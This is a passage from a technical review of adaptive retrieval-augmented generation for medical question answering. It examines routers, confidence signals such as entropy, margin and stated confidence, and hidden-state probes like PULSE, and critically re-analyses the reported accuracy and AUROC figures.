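Marina and colleagues trained classifiers on these features and tested them with Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from each of six general datasets. On average, the model scored 32.8% without retrieval and 38.4% with constant retrieval. Routers using a single group of features scored between 38.2% and 38.9%, about the same as routers that measured the model's uncertainty. A perfect router would have scored 47.1%. By the accuracy identity, retrieval rescued 14.3% of answers and harmed 8.7%, so a router could gain at most 8.7 points over constant retrieval, and the best group of features gained 0.5.

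The routers mostly achieved this by retrieving. On five of the six datasets, they usually retrieved for more than 85% of questions. The exception was TriviaQA, a quiz dataset where always retrieving lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%. There, every group except context relevance cut retrieval to about a third of questions or fewer and restored accuracy to 63.0% to 64.0%, about the same as never retrieving. The classifiers seem to have learned more about which datasets benefit from retrieval than about which questions do.

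Routers save computation, but how much depends on what they are compared with. On one dataset, Marina and colleagues found that their routers used about a third less computation than the least demanding uncertainty method, and about a hundredth as much as a method that calls the model almost 30 times per question. The routers used less because they call the model only once. Constant retrieval also calls the model once, so compared with that policy, routers save only the searches they skip.

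### When the model needs something other than evidence

A wrong direct answer doesn't always mean a fact is missing. *When and How to Augment Your Input* (Chen, Zheng and Cui, 2025) trained a router on 16,000 examples to choose among five routes: answer directly, reason step by step, rewrite the question, search the web, or prompt the model to acknowledge uncertainty. Each training question was labelled with the fastest route that gave the right answer, or with the last route if the other four failed. The router chose the labelled route 74% of the time.

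On a set of science and mathematics exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 44.2% when it answered directly, 63.3% with a search and 65.3% when told to reason step by step. Reasoning took about a third as long as searching per correct answer. The router, which could choose a different method for each question, scored 78.6%. Many medical exam questions also depend on reasoning about a case, so a router that can only choose whether to search may look up evidence when the model needed to reason for longer.

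Routing improves on direct answering by less when the model is stronger. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, routing added 19.6 points to GPT-3.5's direct accuracy but 9.1 to GPT-4o's. With both models, it was about two points more accurate than searching every time and took less than half as long per correct answer.

Classifying a question by type is much easier than telling whether it needs evidence. Bansal and Agarwal (2026), in *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG*, trained simple classifiers to sort 7,727 questions into factual, reasoning and summary questions. The best classifier used only words and word pairs and was right 93.2% of the time. Medical questions were the hardest of the four subjects, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false labels) of 0.80, compared with 0.97 for legal questions. All the medical questions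 came from one long document, which may explain part of the gap. The labels don't record whether a search would have improved the answer, so the 93.2% doesn't measure how well the classifier can tell when a search is needed.

### Routing from a patient description

Clinical text lacks some of the clues that these classifiers rely on. *FIND* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compares a question about Michael Phelps's birthday with one about the currency used in Bill Gates's birthplace, whose wording shows that it takes two steps to answer. A patient's history, examination and test results contain no similar pattern that shows how hard the diagnosis is, and *FIND* argues that small models given a long description fall back on superficial features.

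Their method, also called ICA-RAG, judges each sentence of the description separately, which is easier than judging the whole description at once. Software splits the description into sentences, and a small classifier labels each one. A sentence scores 1 if it is critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if it would help a search, and 0.1 if it is unimportant. The average is the "completeness" of the description. For example, ten sentences with three critical, two helpful and five unimportant score (3 + 1 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.45. If the score is above an upper threshold, the model diagnoses directly. If it is below that threshold, the system searches a database of 5,200 diseases, using only the critical and helpful sentences as queries. If it is also below a lower threshold, the system warns that the diagnosis may be unreliable.

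The training labels came from deleting one sentence at a time. A sentence was labeled critical if the model's diagnosis was right with the full description but wrong without that sentence. It was labeled helpful if it was not critical but a search with it found the correct disease. This method can undervalue a finding that the record mentions twice, because the other mention remains when one is deleted. The labels also depend on what one model could diagnose, so they can become outdated, as Adaptive-RAG's can.

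Jia and colleagues tested the method on three sets of Chinese medical records with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table gives F1 as a percentage. F1 combines the share of the model's diagnoses that were right with the share of the patient's diagnoses that it found.

| Records | Best without retrieval | Best with constant retrieval | Adaptive-RAG | FIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical website (CMEMR) | 48.8 | 49.1 | 49.3 | 50.9 |
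| Hospitals | 38.5 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 40.8 |
| 74 complex cases (CMB-Clin) | 54.8 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 53.5 |

The gains are small, and a prompting method without retrieval did best on the complex cases. Removing the decision step, so that the system searched for every patient, lowered F1 on the website records from 50.9 to 48.1. This is the most direct evidence that the routing helped, but the same step also selects the sentences to search with, which may explain some of the drop.

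The thresholds that Jia and colleagues published, 0.3 and 0.1, are also puzzling because no description can score below 0.1, so the warning could never appear. In their worked examples, a patient scoring 0.47 triggers a search and one scoring 0.27 triggers a warning, which suggests that they used higher thresholds there.

Completeness describes the patient's notes, not the model's knowledge. A thorough account of a rare disease could score highly and get a direct answer from a model trained on little about that disease. A sparse account triggers a literature search, even though the doctor may need another test instead. In the example with the warning, about a patient with knee pain, the search did not prevent a wrong diagnosis.

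### Choosing which medical source to search

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Omni-RAG*, studied where to search rather than whether to search. They assembled MedOmniKB, a collection of textbooks, clinical guidelines, PubMed abstracts, Wikipedia, and a database of medical concepts and drugs. A planner, which is a 7-billion-parameter language model, reads the question and writes up to three queries for each source, or none if it predicts the source won't help.

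A larger model wrote six queries per source for each of the planner's training questions. The system ran them, and the larger model judged whether the retrieved documents supported the known correct answer. The planner then learned to imitate the successful queries and to prefer them to the failed ones. These labels don't depend on whether an answering model already knew the answer, so changing that model should affect them less than it would affect Adaptive-RAG's. However, they are tied to what the corpus contained when the system ran the queries.

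The same planner raised the average scores of three answering models across eight medical tests. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.0% without retrieval, 62.7% when the system sent the original question to every source, and 70.9% with the planner. The corresponding scores were 61.8%, 63.3%, and 70.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 51.3%, 59.3%, and 66.5% for Mistral-7B.

The value of each source varied with the question. Without the PubMed abstracts, Qwen's accuracy on questions about research findings fell from 60.2% to 35.4%. Without the guidelines, its accuracy on a test of treatment planning fell from 61.9% to 52.1%. The planner could also use a source it had not been trained on, though less well. When only textbooks were available, Qwen scored 69.2% on MedQA with a planner trained on all five sources, 65.4% with one that had never trained on textbooks, and 62.8% with an untrained planner. A hospital that adds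 its own protocols might therefore get some of the benefit without retraining the planner.

The researchers dropped every training question for which no source helped, so the planner was never trained on an example where the right plan was not to search. It therefore can't replace a router that decides whether to retrieve. Its sources also don't include the patient's record or the live web.

### Two short questions that look simple

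Suppose that a regulator lowered the maximum dose of a common painkiller last month, and a clinician asks for that drug's maximum daily dose. The question is short and asks for one fact about one subject. In Adaptive-RAG's training set, its label would probably be "no retrieval", which would have been correct when the researchers assigned it. The drug's Wikipedia page has many readers, and the model would rate its own knowledge highly, so Marina and colleagues' features also point towards a direct answer. FIND's score makes little sense for a single sentence, since it can only be 1, 0.5 or 0.1. MedOmniKB's planner would search the guidelines, but it would find the old dose if nobody had updated the corpus since the change.

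Suppose the clinician asks, "Can she restart metformin today?" Metformin is a common diabetes drug whose safety depends on kidney function, so the system has to check her record. The words "she" and "today" point to a record, but simple rules for reading such clues are unreliable. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tested a keyword classifier on 400 questions about patients' records, using phrases such as "new since" to identify questions about change. It classified questions correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time when they needed a specially targeted search.

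Better training could fix the metformin error but not the painkiller error, because the painkiller question had the same wording before the dose changed, when a direct answer was fine, and afterwards, when it was dangerous. Kim, Park and Han prove that, in general, if the same question calls for opposite actions depending on the evidence, a policy that sees only the question must make some errors, however much question-only training data it has. If clinicians ask a question 100 times and a search would improve the answer 30 times, a router that always answers directly fails on those 30, and one that always searches makes 70 unnecessary searches. A fixed rule that forces a search for every dosing question also results in those 70 unnecessary searches. To do better, the router would need the date the dosing advice last changed, which is not in the question.

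## Does the model's own confidence show when it should retrieve?

The most common selective router has the model answer first. If the model is confident in this draft, the system returns it. If not, the system searches, adds the passages to the prompt and has the model answer again. The model's confidence gives the router some evidence of what that particular model knows, which the question alone does not. Because the confidence scores come from the model itself, developers don't have to update labels when they switch models, though they may need a new threshold.

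### Five ways to measure confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. When a prompt asks for only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, the probabilities of the letters show how strongly the model favours each option. She and colleagues, who ran the most direct medical test of this kind of router, compared five signals. Three use the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the model gives to the options:

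- maximum probability = the largest pᵢ
- margin = the largest pᵢ minus the second largest
- entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero if one option has all the probability and highest if every option is equally likely

The other two require the model to write more:

- agreement = the share of repeated answers, sampled with some randomness, that match the model's main answer
- stated confidence = the model's rating of its own certainty, converted to a scale from 0 to 1

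Suppose a model answers two questions with four options each and gives its preferred option a probability of 0.55 both times. On the first question, the other options get 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. On the second, they get 0.15 each.

| Signal | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Margin | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 1.07 | 1.18 |

The second question's larger margin suggests more confidence than on the first, but its higher entropy suggests less. A router that searches when the margin is below 0.30 would look up only the first question, while one that searches when entropy is above 1.10 would look up only the second. If the model answered the first question five more times and chose the same option three times, agreement would be 3/5, or 0.6. If it rated its certainty at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, converting that linearly to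 a 0-to-1 scale would give (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.75.

Most clinical answers are longer than one letter. For these, *Decide Then Retrieve* averages the negative log probability of every token in the draft, using −(1/T) Σ log P(token), where T is the number of tokens. On two sets of general questions, direct answers became steadily less accurate as the researchers accepted drafts with higher scores, so the score tracks errors.

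Averages like this also reflect uncertainty about wording. A model that is sure of the drug may split its probability between "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", two names for the same drug. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a remedy called semantic entropy, in which the system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same and calculates the entropy of the groups. A harder problem to fix is that entropy mixes a lack of knowledge with randomness that no evidence would remove, such as the choice between two equally good treatments.

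### The case for simple signals

Simple confidence signals can compete with much more elaborate systems for deciding when to retrieve. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared 35 methods, of which 27 were existing uncertainty measures and eight were recent systems built for the purpose, including Adaptive-RAG and FLARE. Llama-3.1-8B answered 500 questions from each of six general-knowledge datasets, with keyword search over Wikipedia.

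On TriviaQA, where retrieving for every question lowered accuracy, a router that used the highest entropy of any token in the draft scored 65.0% and searched for 22% of questions. Answering every question directly scored 63.6%. On Natural Questions, a router that measured the similarity of several sampled answers scored 51.2% and searched for 58% of questions, while retrieving for every question scored 49.6%.

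On the other four datasets, the five leading signals triggered a search for at least 90% of questions, and scores were about the same as with constant retrieval. The elaborate systems did better on questions that take several steps. On one such dataset, DRAGIN, which searches repeatedly as it writes, scored 45.6%, compared with 38.4% for the best simple signal. However, DRAGIN's own signal was worse than chance at separating right direct answers from wrong ones on that dataset (AUROC 0.46), so its lead probably came from searching more than once rather than from choosing when to search.

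The simple methods also made fewer calls to the model, at most two per question compared with 80 for one elaborate system, although Moskvoretskii and colleagues appear to count several sampled answers as one call. The five leading signals had a modest ability to spot errors, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.74. When the researchers trained a router on one dataset and tested it on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the router got worse at recognising which questions the model could answer and tended to search more often.

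When a system can read a model's token probabilities, they can be a better guide than the model's stated confidence to whether it has answered a medical exam question correctly. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 MedQA questions. The probability of the chosen letter had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87 for separating right answers from wrong ones, and generally worked better for the more accurate models. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.70, because the models typically rated themselves between 90 and 100 out of 100 whether they were right or wrong. GPT-4o was right on 98% of the answers with a token probability above the best threshold and 66% of those below it.

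*MADE* (2026) found the same ranking on a different task, sorting reports of problems with medical devices. Entropy did best, and stated uncertainty did so poorly that the researchers advise against using it.

Developers can't always follow that advice. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither provided token probabilities at the time. In July 2026, Sah, Zhang and Lian (*Beyond Self-Knowledge*, 2026) could not get usable token probabilities from an OpenAI, a Google or an Anthropic model, all reached through one shared service. For many commercial models, that leaves stated confidence or repeated sampling. Repeated sampling can mislead too, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by agreement between samples and found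 that even the strongest models it tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident on hard clinical problems.

### Three medical tests

She and colleagues tested whether confidence-based routing still works as medical questions get harder, using 500 questions from each of three tests. Their main model, Qwen2.5-32B, first answered each question directly. If the margin between its top two options reached a threshold, the system kept the answer. Otherwise, it used embedding search to find five documents and the model answered again. The researchers tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and reported the best result. This favours the router, because a real system has to fix its threshold in advance.

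| Test | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with constant retrieval | Reported change, in points | Answers helped / hurt | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | +2.4 | 23 / 17 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | 79.4% | −1.4 | 11 / 13 | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | +11.2 | 66 / 13 | 0.506 |

The model's confidence margin was good at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones on the two easier tests, where retrieval made little difference. On MedXpertQA, where retrieval helped most, the margin was no better than chance. The researchers call this a paradox and conclude that a medical system should retrieve by default unless its developers have checked the confidence signal on the kind of question it will face.

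They then tried four corrections to the confidence signal. The first reversed the ranking, and the second stretched the scores while keeping their order. The third gave more weight to questions that resembled MedQA, where they expected the model's confidence to be more reliable. The fourth combined these approaches. The highest AUROC on MedXpertQA was 0.507, and with every version, the best policy was to retrieve for all 500 questions.

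Two of these corrections could not have worked, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Stretching the scores leaves it unchanged, and reversing them turns 0.506 into 0.494. The other two corrections add information about the question, which does change the order. Their failure is better evidence that the margin contained little useful signal, though it does not rule out a signal of another kind.

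### Larger models

She and her colleagues repeated the test on five much larger models, with 200 questions from each set. They used stated confidence because their service restricted access to token probabilities. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence.

| Model | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | MedXpertQA | Direct accuracy on MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.869 | 0.649 | 0.614 | 57.5% |
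| GLM-5.1 | 0.842 | 0.627 | 0.538 | 45.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.815 | 0.674 | 0.532 | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.542 | 0.485 | 0.408 | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.461 | 0.529 | 0.493 | 30.5% |

The table shows two different patterns, although the researchers say that the paradox appears in all five models. For the first three models, stated confidence was useful on MedQA but much less useful on MedXpertQA. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, there was little sign that it was useful on any test. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the results, since the first three models had far lower AUROCs on MMLU-Pro than on MedQA, even though they answered about 90% of the questions correctly on both.

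She and her colleagues also give no retrieval results for these models. The replication therefore supports only half of the paradox, that confidence is a weak signal on hard questions, and doesn't show that retrieval would have helped on them. Token probabilities might have worked better than stated confidence, which was the weakest signal in Bentegeac and colleagues' tests.

### How far the MedXpertQA result can be trusted

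The main model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered 74 of 500 questions correctly (14.8%), close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten options. This score would be expected if the model knew 27 answers and guessed the rest at random, getting about 47 more right by luck. Its confidence could not distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a signal that perfectly identified the 27 known answers would have an AUROC of only about 0.68. Zuo and colleagues, who built MedXpertQA, described this model's performance as nearly equivalent to random selection and tested no smaller model.

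The way they built the test may also make confidence signals perform worse. They removed every question that any of three small models answered correctly in all four attempts. One of the three was Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller version of the model that She and colleagues used. This removed many of the questions that such a model would answer confidently and correctly, but kept those it would answer confidently and wrongly. They also had two other language models add wrong options that would seem plausible to experts. Nobody filters a clinician's questions like this, so confidence may work better on specialist questions in practice.

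Guessing can't explain the results for the larger models, which did much better than chance. By the same reasoning, a perfect signal of what GLM-5.1 knew would have an AUROC of about 0.93, but the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.538.

The source of the 11.2-point gain is also unclear. The corpus was 10,000 documents from the training set of MedQA, a collection of licensing exam questions with answers, so the "evidence" was probably other exam questions rather than guidelines or research. Oddly, this corpus helped little on MedQA, the source of its documents, but much more on a specialist test. One possible reason is overlap, because Zuo and colleagues took some of the specialist test's questions from the same US licensing exam and reworded them. Another is that solved examples helped a poorly performing model with the format. Because She and colleagues don't show what the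 system retrieved, we can't infer much from the gain about what a search of the medical literature would add.

The published counts of questions that retrieval helped or hurt don't quite match the reported accuracies. On MedXpertQA, retrieval helped with 66 questions and hurt with 13, a net gain of 53 out of 500, or 10.6 points, while the accuracies show a gain of 11.2. On MedQA, the counts give a gain of 1.2 points and the accuracies 2.4. On MMLU-Pro, the counts give a loss of 0.4 points and the accuracies 1.4. The gain on MedXpertQA is large by either measure, but the changes on the other two tests are small enough to be chance, so the study doesn't establish that retrieval helped on MedQA or hurt on MMLU-Pro.

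The AUROCs that She and colleagues report for the margin on MedXpertQA also vary, from 0.506 in their main results to 0.45 in a comparison of signals and 0.391 in a test of all five signals on 200 questions. In that last test, maximum probability and entropy also scored about 0.39, stated confidence scored 0.391, and agreement scored 0.522. The researchers take the figures below 0.5 to mean that higher confidence went with wrong answers.

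A sample of 200 is small for that conclusion. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for estimating the standard error of an AUROC:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn}

Here A is the AUROC, m and n are the numbers of right and wrong answers, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). If about 30 of the 200 answers were right, a useless signal with a true AUROC of 0.5 would have a standard error of 0.057. Its measured AUROC would fall between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples, so the figures near 0.39 are at the edge of that range. For the 500 questions in the main test, the 95% range around 0.506 is about 0.43 to 0.58, which rules out a strong signal but not a weak one.

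The larger models gave few wrong answers on the easy test, MedQA. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 96% of its questions correctly, so its AUROC of 0.542 depends on only eight wrong answers, and the true value could plausibly be between 0.34 and 0.74. However, Qwen3.7-Plus's drop in AUROC from 0.869 to 0.614 is too large to be due to chance.

The routing scores from the 200-question test are harder to interpret. Constant retrieval scored 27.0%, random retrieval 19.4%, and routers using the five signals between 17.5% and 19.0%. These router scores can't come from the best thresholds, because a threshold set to retrieve every time would score 27.0%. She and colleagues don't report how often the routers or the random policy searched. If the random policy searched more often, that alone could explain its lead of less than two points.

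### A wrong answer is not always one that evidence can fix

Most of these AUROCs measure how well confidence predicts a wrong answer, but a router needs to predict whether retrieval will change the result. In the painkiller example, the model may be very confident in the old dose because all its training text gave that dose, and a search would correct it. The model may also be unsure about a disease that nobody understands well, and a search would find nothing to settle the question.

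She and colleagues' counts for MedXpertQA show how far apart the two predictions can be:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right directly (74) | 61 | 13 |
| Wrong directly (426) | 66 | 360 |

Answering directly, the model got 426 questions wrong, and retrieval fixed only 66 of them. The other 360 strongly affect the AUROC for errors but have no effect on how many questions a router can get right. A signal that gave its lowest scores to these 360 questions and did not separate the remaining 140 would have an AUROC of 0.92 for errors, yet searching for the 360 would not correct any answers. A signal that gave its lowest scores to the 66 fixable questions and did not separate the rest would have an AUROC of only 0.58, but a router using it would answer 140 questions correctly, the most that any router could.

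An AUROC of 0.506 for errors is therefore weak evidence that a signal is useless for routing. The search over thresholds is better evidence, because no threshold beat constant retrieval. But by the counts, even a perfect router would have beaten constant retrieval by only 13 questions, or 2.6 points. On MedQA, a perfect router would have beaten the better fixed policy by 17 questions, or 3.4 points, a slightly larger possible gain even though retrieval seemed to matter much less there. The researchers report the routed system's accuracy only for MedXpertQA, so it is unclear how much of the 3.4 points a router would have gained on MedQA using a signal with an AUROC of 0.781.

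The advice to retrieve by default also depends more on how many answers retrieval rescues and harms than on the model's confidence being a poor guide. Constant retrieval did well on MedXpertQA because it rescued five times as many answers as it harmed. Kim and colleagues found that conventional retrieval harmed more answers than it rescued for GPT-5.4 on published clinical cases, which lowered its score by five points. A developer has to measure rescues and harms for their own model and corpus before choosing a default.

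### Predicting the benefit directly

Sah and colleagues tested whether stated confidence predicts the benefit of retrieval. They gave 3,000 general-knowledge questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the reference answer. Retrieval improved the score in about 35% of cases. Low stated confidence predicted these cases with an AUROC of 0.628, which is better than chance but far from reliable. For each model, confidence correlated more strongly with the quality of the final answer (0.28 to 0.31) than with the benefit of retrieval (0.13 to 0.17).

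The models were badly overconfident. GPT-5.5's average stated confidence was 85%, but only 36% of its answers matched the reference exactly. The researchers could still use confidence to route questions because they set a separate threshold for each model, but the overconfidence made those thresholds extreme. GPT-5.5 and Gemini searched unless their stated confidence was 100%, which meant searching for 98.5% of questions with GPT-5.5 and 62.8% with Gemini.

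Routing scored 0.483 on average, compared with 0.467 for constant retrieval and 0.401 for direct answers. The gain over constant retrieval probably did not come from routing. GPT-5.5, which almost always searched, gained 0.016 over constant retrieval, the same as the average for all three models. On one dataset it searched for every question and still scored 0.015 higher than with constant retrieval, so that difference must come from something else, such as the prompt or random variation between runs.

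When Sah and colleagues removed that difference by reusing answers from the two fixed policies, Gemini scored about the same as with constant retrieval while searching for 62.6% of questions. So confidence may save searches without improving accuracy. It did not save computation overall, because asking for a draft and a confidence rating meant processing 28.2% more tokens than constant retrieval. These results don't show whether such a signal can ration passages when reading them takes a lot of computation, as Dong and colleagues propose.

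Other signals may better predict how much retrieval helps. *CWM* (2026) compared two signals on three open models. Entropy, averaged over the words of the question, had a correlation of 0.12 to 0.21 with the gain from retrieval. A score based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a whole text is under the model, had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46.

The benefit of retrieval also depends on what the search returns, which no measure of the direct answer can show. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore treats the usefulness of the retrieved text and the quality of the final answer as separate things to predict. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) compared predictors that had access to different amounts of information. They defined the gain as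 the logarithm of the ratio of answer quality with retrieval to answer quality without it, and tested two models with 8 to 10 billion parameters on three general datasets.

| What the predictor uses | Correlation with the actual gain |
|---|---|
| Word statistics from the question | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Question and retrieved passages (trained) | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| Fall in entropy from the direct answer to the answer with retrieval | −0.04 to 0.56 |
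| Question, passages and direct answer (trained) | 0.36 to 0.69 |
| Question, passages and both answers (trained) | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The comparison puts the question-only predictors at a disadvantage, because they only measure how rare or distinctive the words are, while the strongest methods were trained on 24,000 questions per dataset. But the trained predictors did improve with more information, and they improved most when they could compare both answers. Dado and colleagues also trained a predictor on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes before it writes. This predictor did better than one using passages alone, and it didn't need a full answer.

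All the trained predictors need the retrieved passages, so a system that uses these predictors has to search for every question. It can still discard passages that would make the answer worse.

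## Can the model decide to search while it is reasoning?

A router that makes a single decision can miss an error that arises partway through an answer. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an exam question about how blood flow in the leg veins looks on ultrasound. The model answered in seven steps. The first four correctly described the technique and the vein valves. The fifth described the flow as "triphasic", which is true of limb arteries but not of veins. The sixth contained an invented mechanism for the three phases, and the seventh gave the wrong option.

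The question is short and about a common test, so it gives no hint of this mistake. A search before the first step might have helped, but the system could have searched only with the question's words. After the fifth step, it has a specific claim to check. Waiting for the whole draft also has a drawback, because a confidence score averaged over all seven steps mixes the false steps with four sound ones.

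In a longer case, the right search terms may not be clear at the start. In one of the JAMA cases, an eight-year-old girl has lesions on both retinas and a pigmented spot on her arm, and the model has to choose what to do next. The likely cause is neurofibromatosis type 2, a rare genetic disorder, but it isn't mentioned in any of the answer options. A system that searches once, before it starts reasoning, has to find the right passage from a description of the signs.

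Longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to make an error. If each of five steps had an independent 10% chance of containing a false statement, 41% of answers would contain at least one.

To let a system search as it reasons, developers can either add a separate program that monitors the model and triggers a search when it detects a problem, or train the model to request searches itself.

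### Earlier triggers

FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR are three earlier systems of the first kind. FLARE searches when the next sentence contains a low-probability token. DRAGIN, as Zhao and colleagues ran it, searches when the entropy of any token in a reasoning step exceeds a threshold. It builds the query from the words the model weights most heavily at that point.

SeaKR decides when to search from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers behind its output. It has the model write several versions of the next reasoning step and searches if their hidden states differ widely. After a search, it chooses between the original step and one written with the evidence.

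FLARE and DRAGIN use output probabilities to trigger searches, so they can search when the model is uncertain about wording rather than missing a fact. SeaKR avoids some of these unnecessary searches but has to generate each step several times.

### How PULSE detects a false step

PULSE, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, also reads hidden states but needs only one version of each step. A language model processes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new hidden state. The researchers noticed that these states changed more erratically from layer to layer when a step contained a factual error. The difference remained when they compared steps of similar length and structure. PULSE turns this observation into a trigger:

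1. The prompt tells the model to begin each reasoning step with the word "Step", so that software can tell where one ends.
2. When the model finishes a step, PULSE averages the hidden states of all its tokens, separately at each layer. This gives one list of numbers, h, per layer.
3. It measures how far h turns and how far it moves between each layer and the next.
4. A small neural network, called a probe, converts these measurements into a probability that the step contains an error.
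5. If the probability is above a threshold, the system searches, adds a passage to the prompt and has the model rewrite the step. Otherwise, the model carries on.

For the third step, PULSE uses two formulas:

- change of angle = angle between h at this layer and the next ÷ angle between h at the first and last layers
- change of size = distance between h at this layer and the next ÷ distance between h at the first and last layers

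Dividing by the overall change makes different steps comparable. If h moved in a straight line, the size changes would add up to 1, and a less direct path gives a higher total. "First" and "last" are the ends of a range of mainly middle and late layers, which the researchers chose because it worked best on their validation questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the range is layers 7 to 25, which gives 18 changes of angle and 18 of size, so the probe's input is only 36 numbers per step.

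Zhao and colleagues trained the probe on 4,348 steps from 1,173 medical exam questions. A GPT model that could see the correct answers labelled each step and marked 26% as containing a false claim. Two graduate students then checked the labels for every question the model got wrong and for a sample of those it got right.

The system builds the search query from the main words of the flagged step, such as its nouns, verbs and numbers. If the step names the wrong disease, the system will search for the wrong disease, as with Kim and colleagues' query reformulation. The system also leaves earlier steps unchanged. If the probe misses a false statement in the second step and flags the fourth, the model rewrites the fourth with the false statement still in its context.

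### How well the probe works

The table shows the AUROC of several signals for telling false steps from sound ones. The probe's training data included questions from MedMCQA but not the biology questions, which come from MMLU-Pro. ReProbe, another trained probe, reads the full hidden states at the end of each step instead of measuring how they change.

| Signal | Qwen2.5-7B, MedMCQA | Qwen2.5-7B, biology | Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | Llama-3.1-8B, biology |
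|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.604 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.609 |
| Entropy | 0.626 | 0.470 | 0.545 | 0.592 |
| ReProbe | 0.735 | 0.679 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| PULSE | 0.739 | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.793 |

Both probes clearly beat the signals based on output probabilities. On MedMCQA, PULSE was barely better than ReProbe, so most of the advantage there comes from training a probe on hidden states, regardless of its features. PULSE's features helped more on the biology questions, which suggests that they transfer better to new material.

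The probe seems to detect more than the hedging already visible in the model's text, such as "the significance is unclear". When Zhao and colleagues removed every step that contained words such as "might" or "unclear", PULSE's AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.746 to 0.744 on MedMCQA and from 0.712 to 0.704 on biology.

An AUROC of about 0.74 still means many false alarms. With the threshold at 0.5, PULSE caught 86% of Qwen's false steps on MedMCQA, but half of the steps it flagged were correct. On biology, it caught 68%, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged steps were correct. Each false alarm triggers an unnecessary search and may lead the model to replace a correct step with a worse one.

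Zhao and colleagues also trained the probe on small models' mistakes on exam questions, and they did not test it on facts that have changed. A model may process an outdated dose as smoothly as a current one, in which case PULSE would not trigger a search.

### What the searches did to the answers

Zhao and colleagues compared PULSE with the other triggers on four sets of questions, using the same evidence for every method. The table gives accuracy and the average number of searches per question on 1,511 JAMA cases. IRCoT searches at every step.

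| Method | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Searches | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without search | 50.3% | 0 | 53.5% | 0 |
| IRCoT | 53.9% | 4.4 | 58.3% | 6.8 |
| DRAGIN | 53.7% | 5.7 | 51.5% | 2.8 |
| SeaKR | 54.9% | 4.1 | 55.7% | 4.9 |
| ReProbe as trigger | 56.2% | 3.1 | 55.7% | 2.5 |
| PULSE | 58.8% | 3.0 | 57.8% | 1.9 |

A poor search trigger can be worse than none. With Llama, DRAGIN scored two points below plain reasoning even though it searched almost three times per question. Searching the evidence at every step raised Llama's score by nearly five points, so the evidence itself was not the problem. SeaKR did even worse in one test, lowering Qwen's accuracy on biology from 72.5% to 63.9%.

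Averaged over all four sets, PULSE scored 70.0% with Qwen and 68.9% with Llama, while searching at every step scored 69.3% with Qwen and 70.0% with Llama. PULSE used 46% fewer searches with Qwen and 72% fewer with Llama, so the researchers' headline claim of a 72% reduction matches only the Llama result.

### Evidence made to measure

These results depend on an unusually helpful corpus. For each benchmark, GPT-5.1 received the questions, the correct answers and a model's reasoning, and wrote the facts needed to support or correct each step. The researchers then removed statements that revealed an answer. This produced 20,225 statements for the JAMA cases, or about 13 per case, many of which addressed mistakes a model had made. On a sample of 300 MedMCQA questions, searching this kind of corpus at every step raised Qwen's accuracy from 57.0% to 85.3%. Kim and colleagues found no comparable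 gain from conventional search of real medical texts.

In the case of the eight-year-old girl, PULSE flagged Qwen's second step, which described the unusual shape of the lesions but did not explain it. The search returned a statement that retinal membranes in neurofibromatosis type 2 often look spiky and project forward into the eye, almost exactly as the case describes. The model then correctly recommended genetic testing. When ReProbe controlled the searches, it flagged the first step, and the system retrieved a statement about early surgery for the same disorder. That statement was also relevant, but it led the model towards surgery before the diagnosis was confirmed, and the model chose the wrong option.

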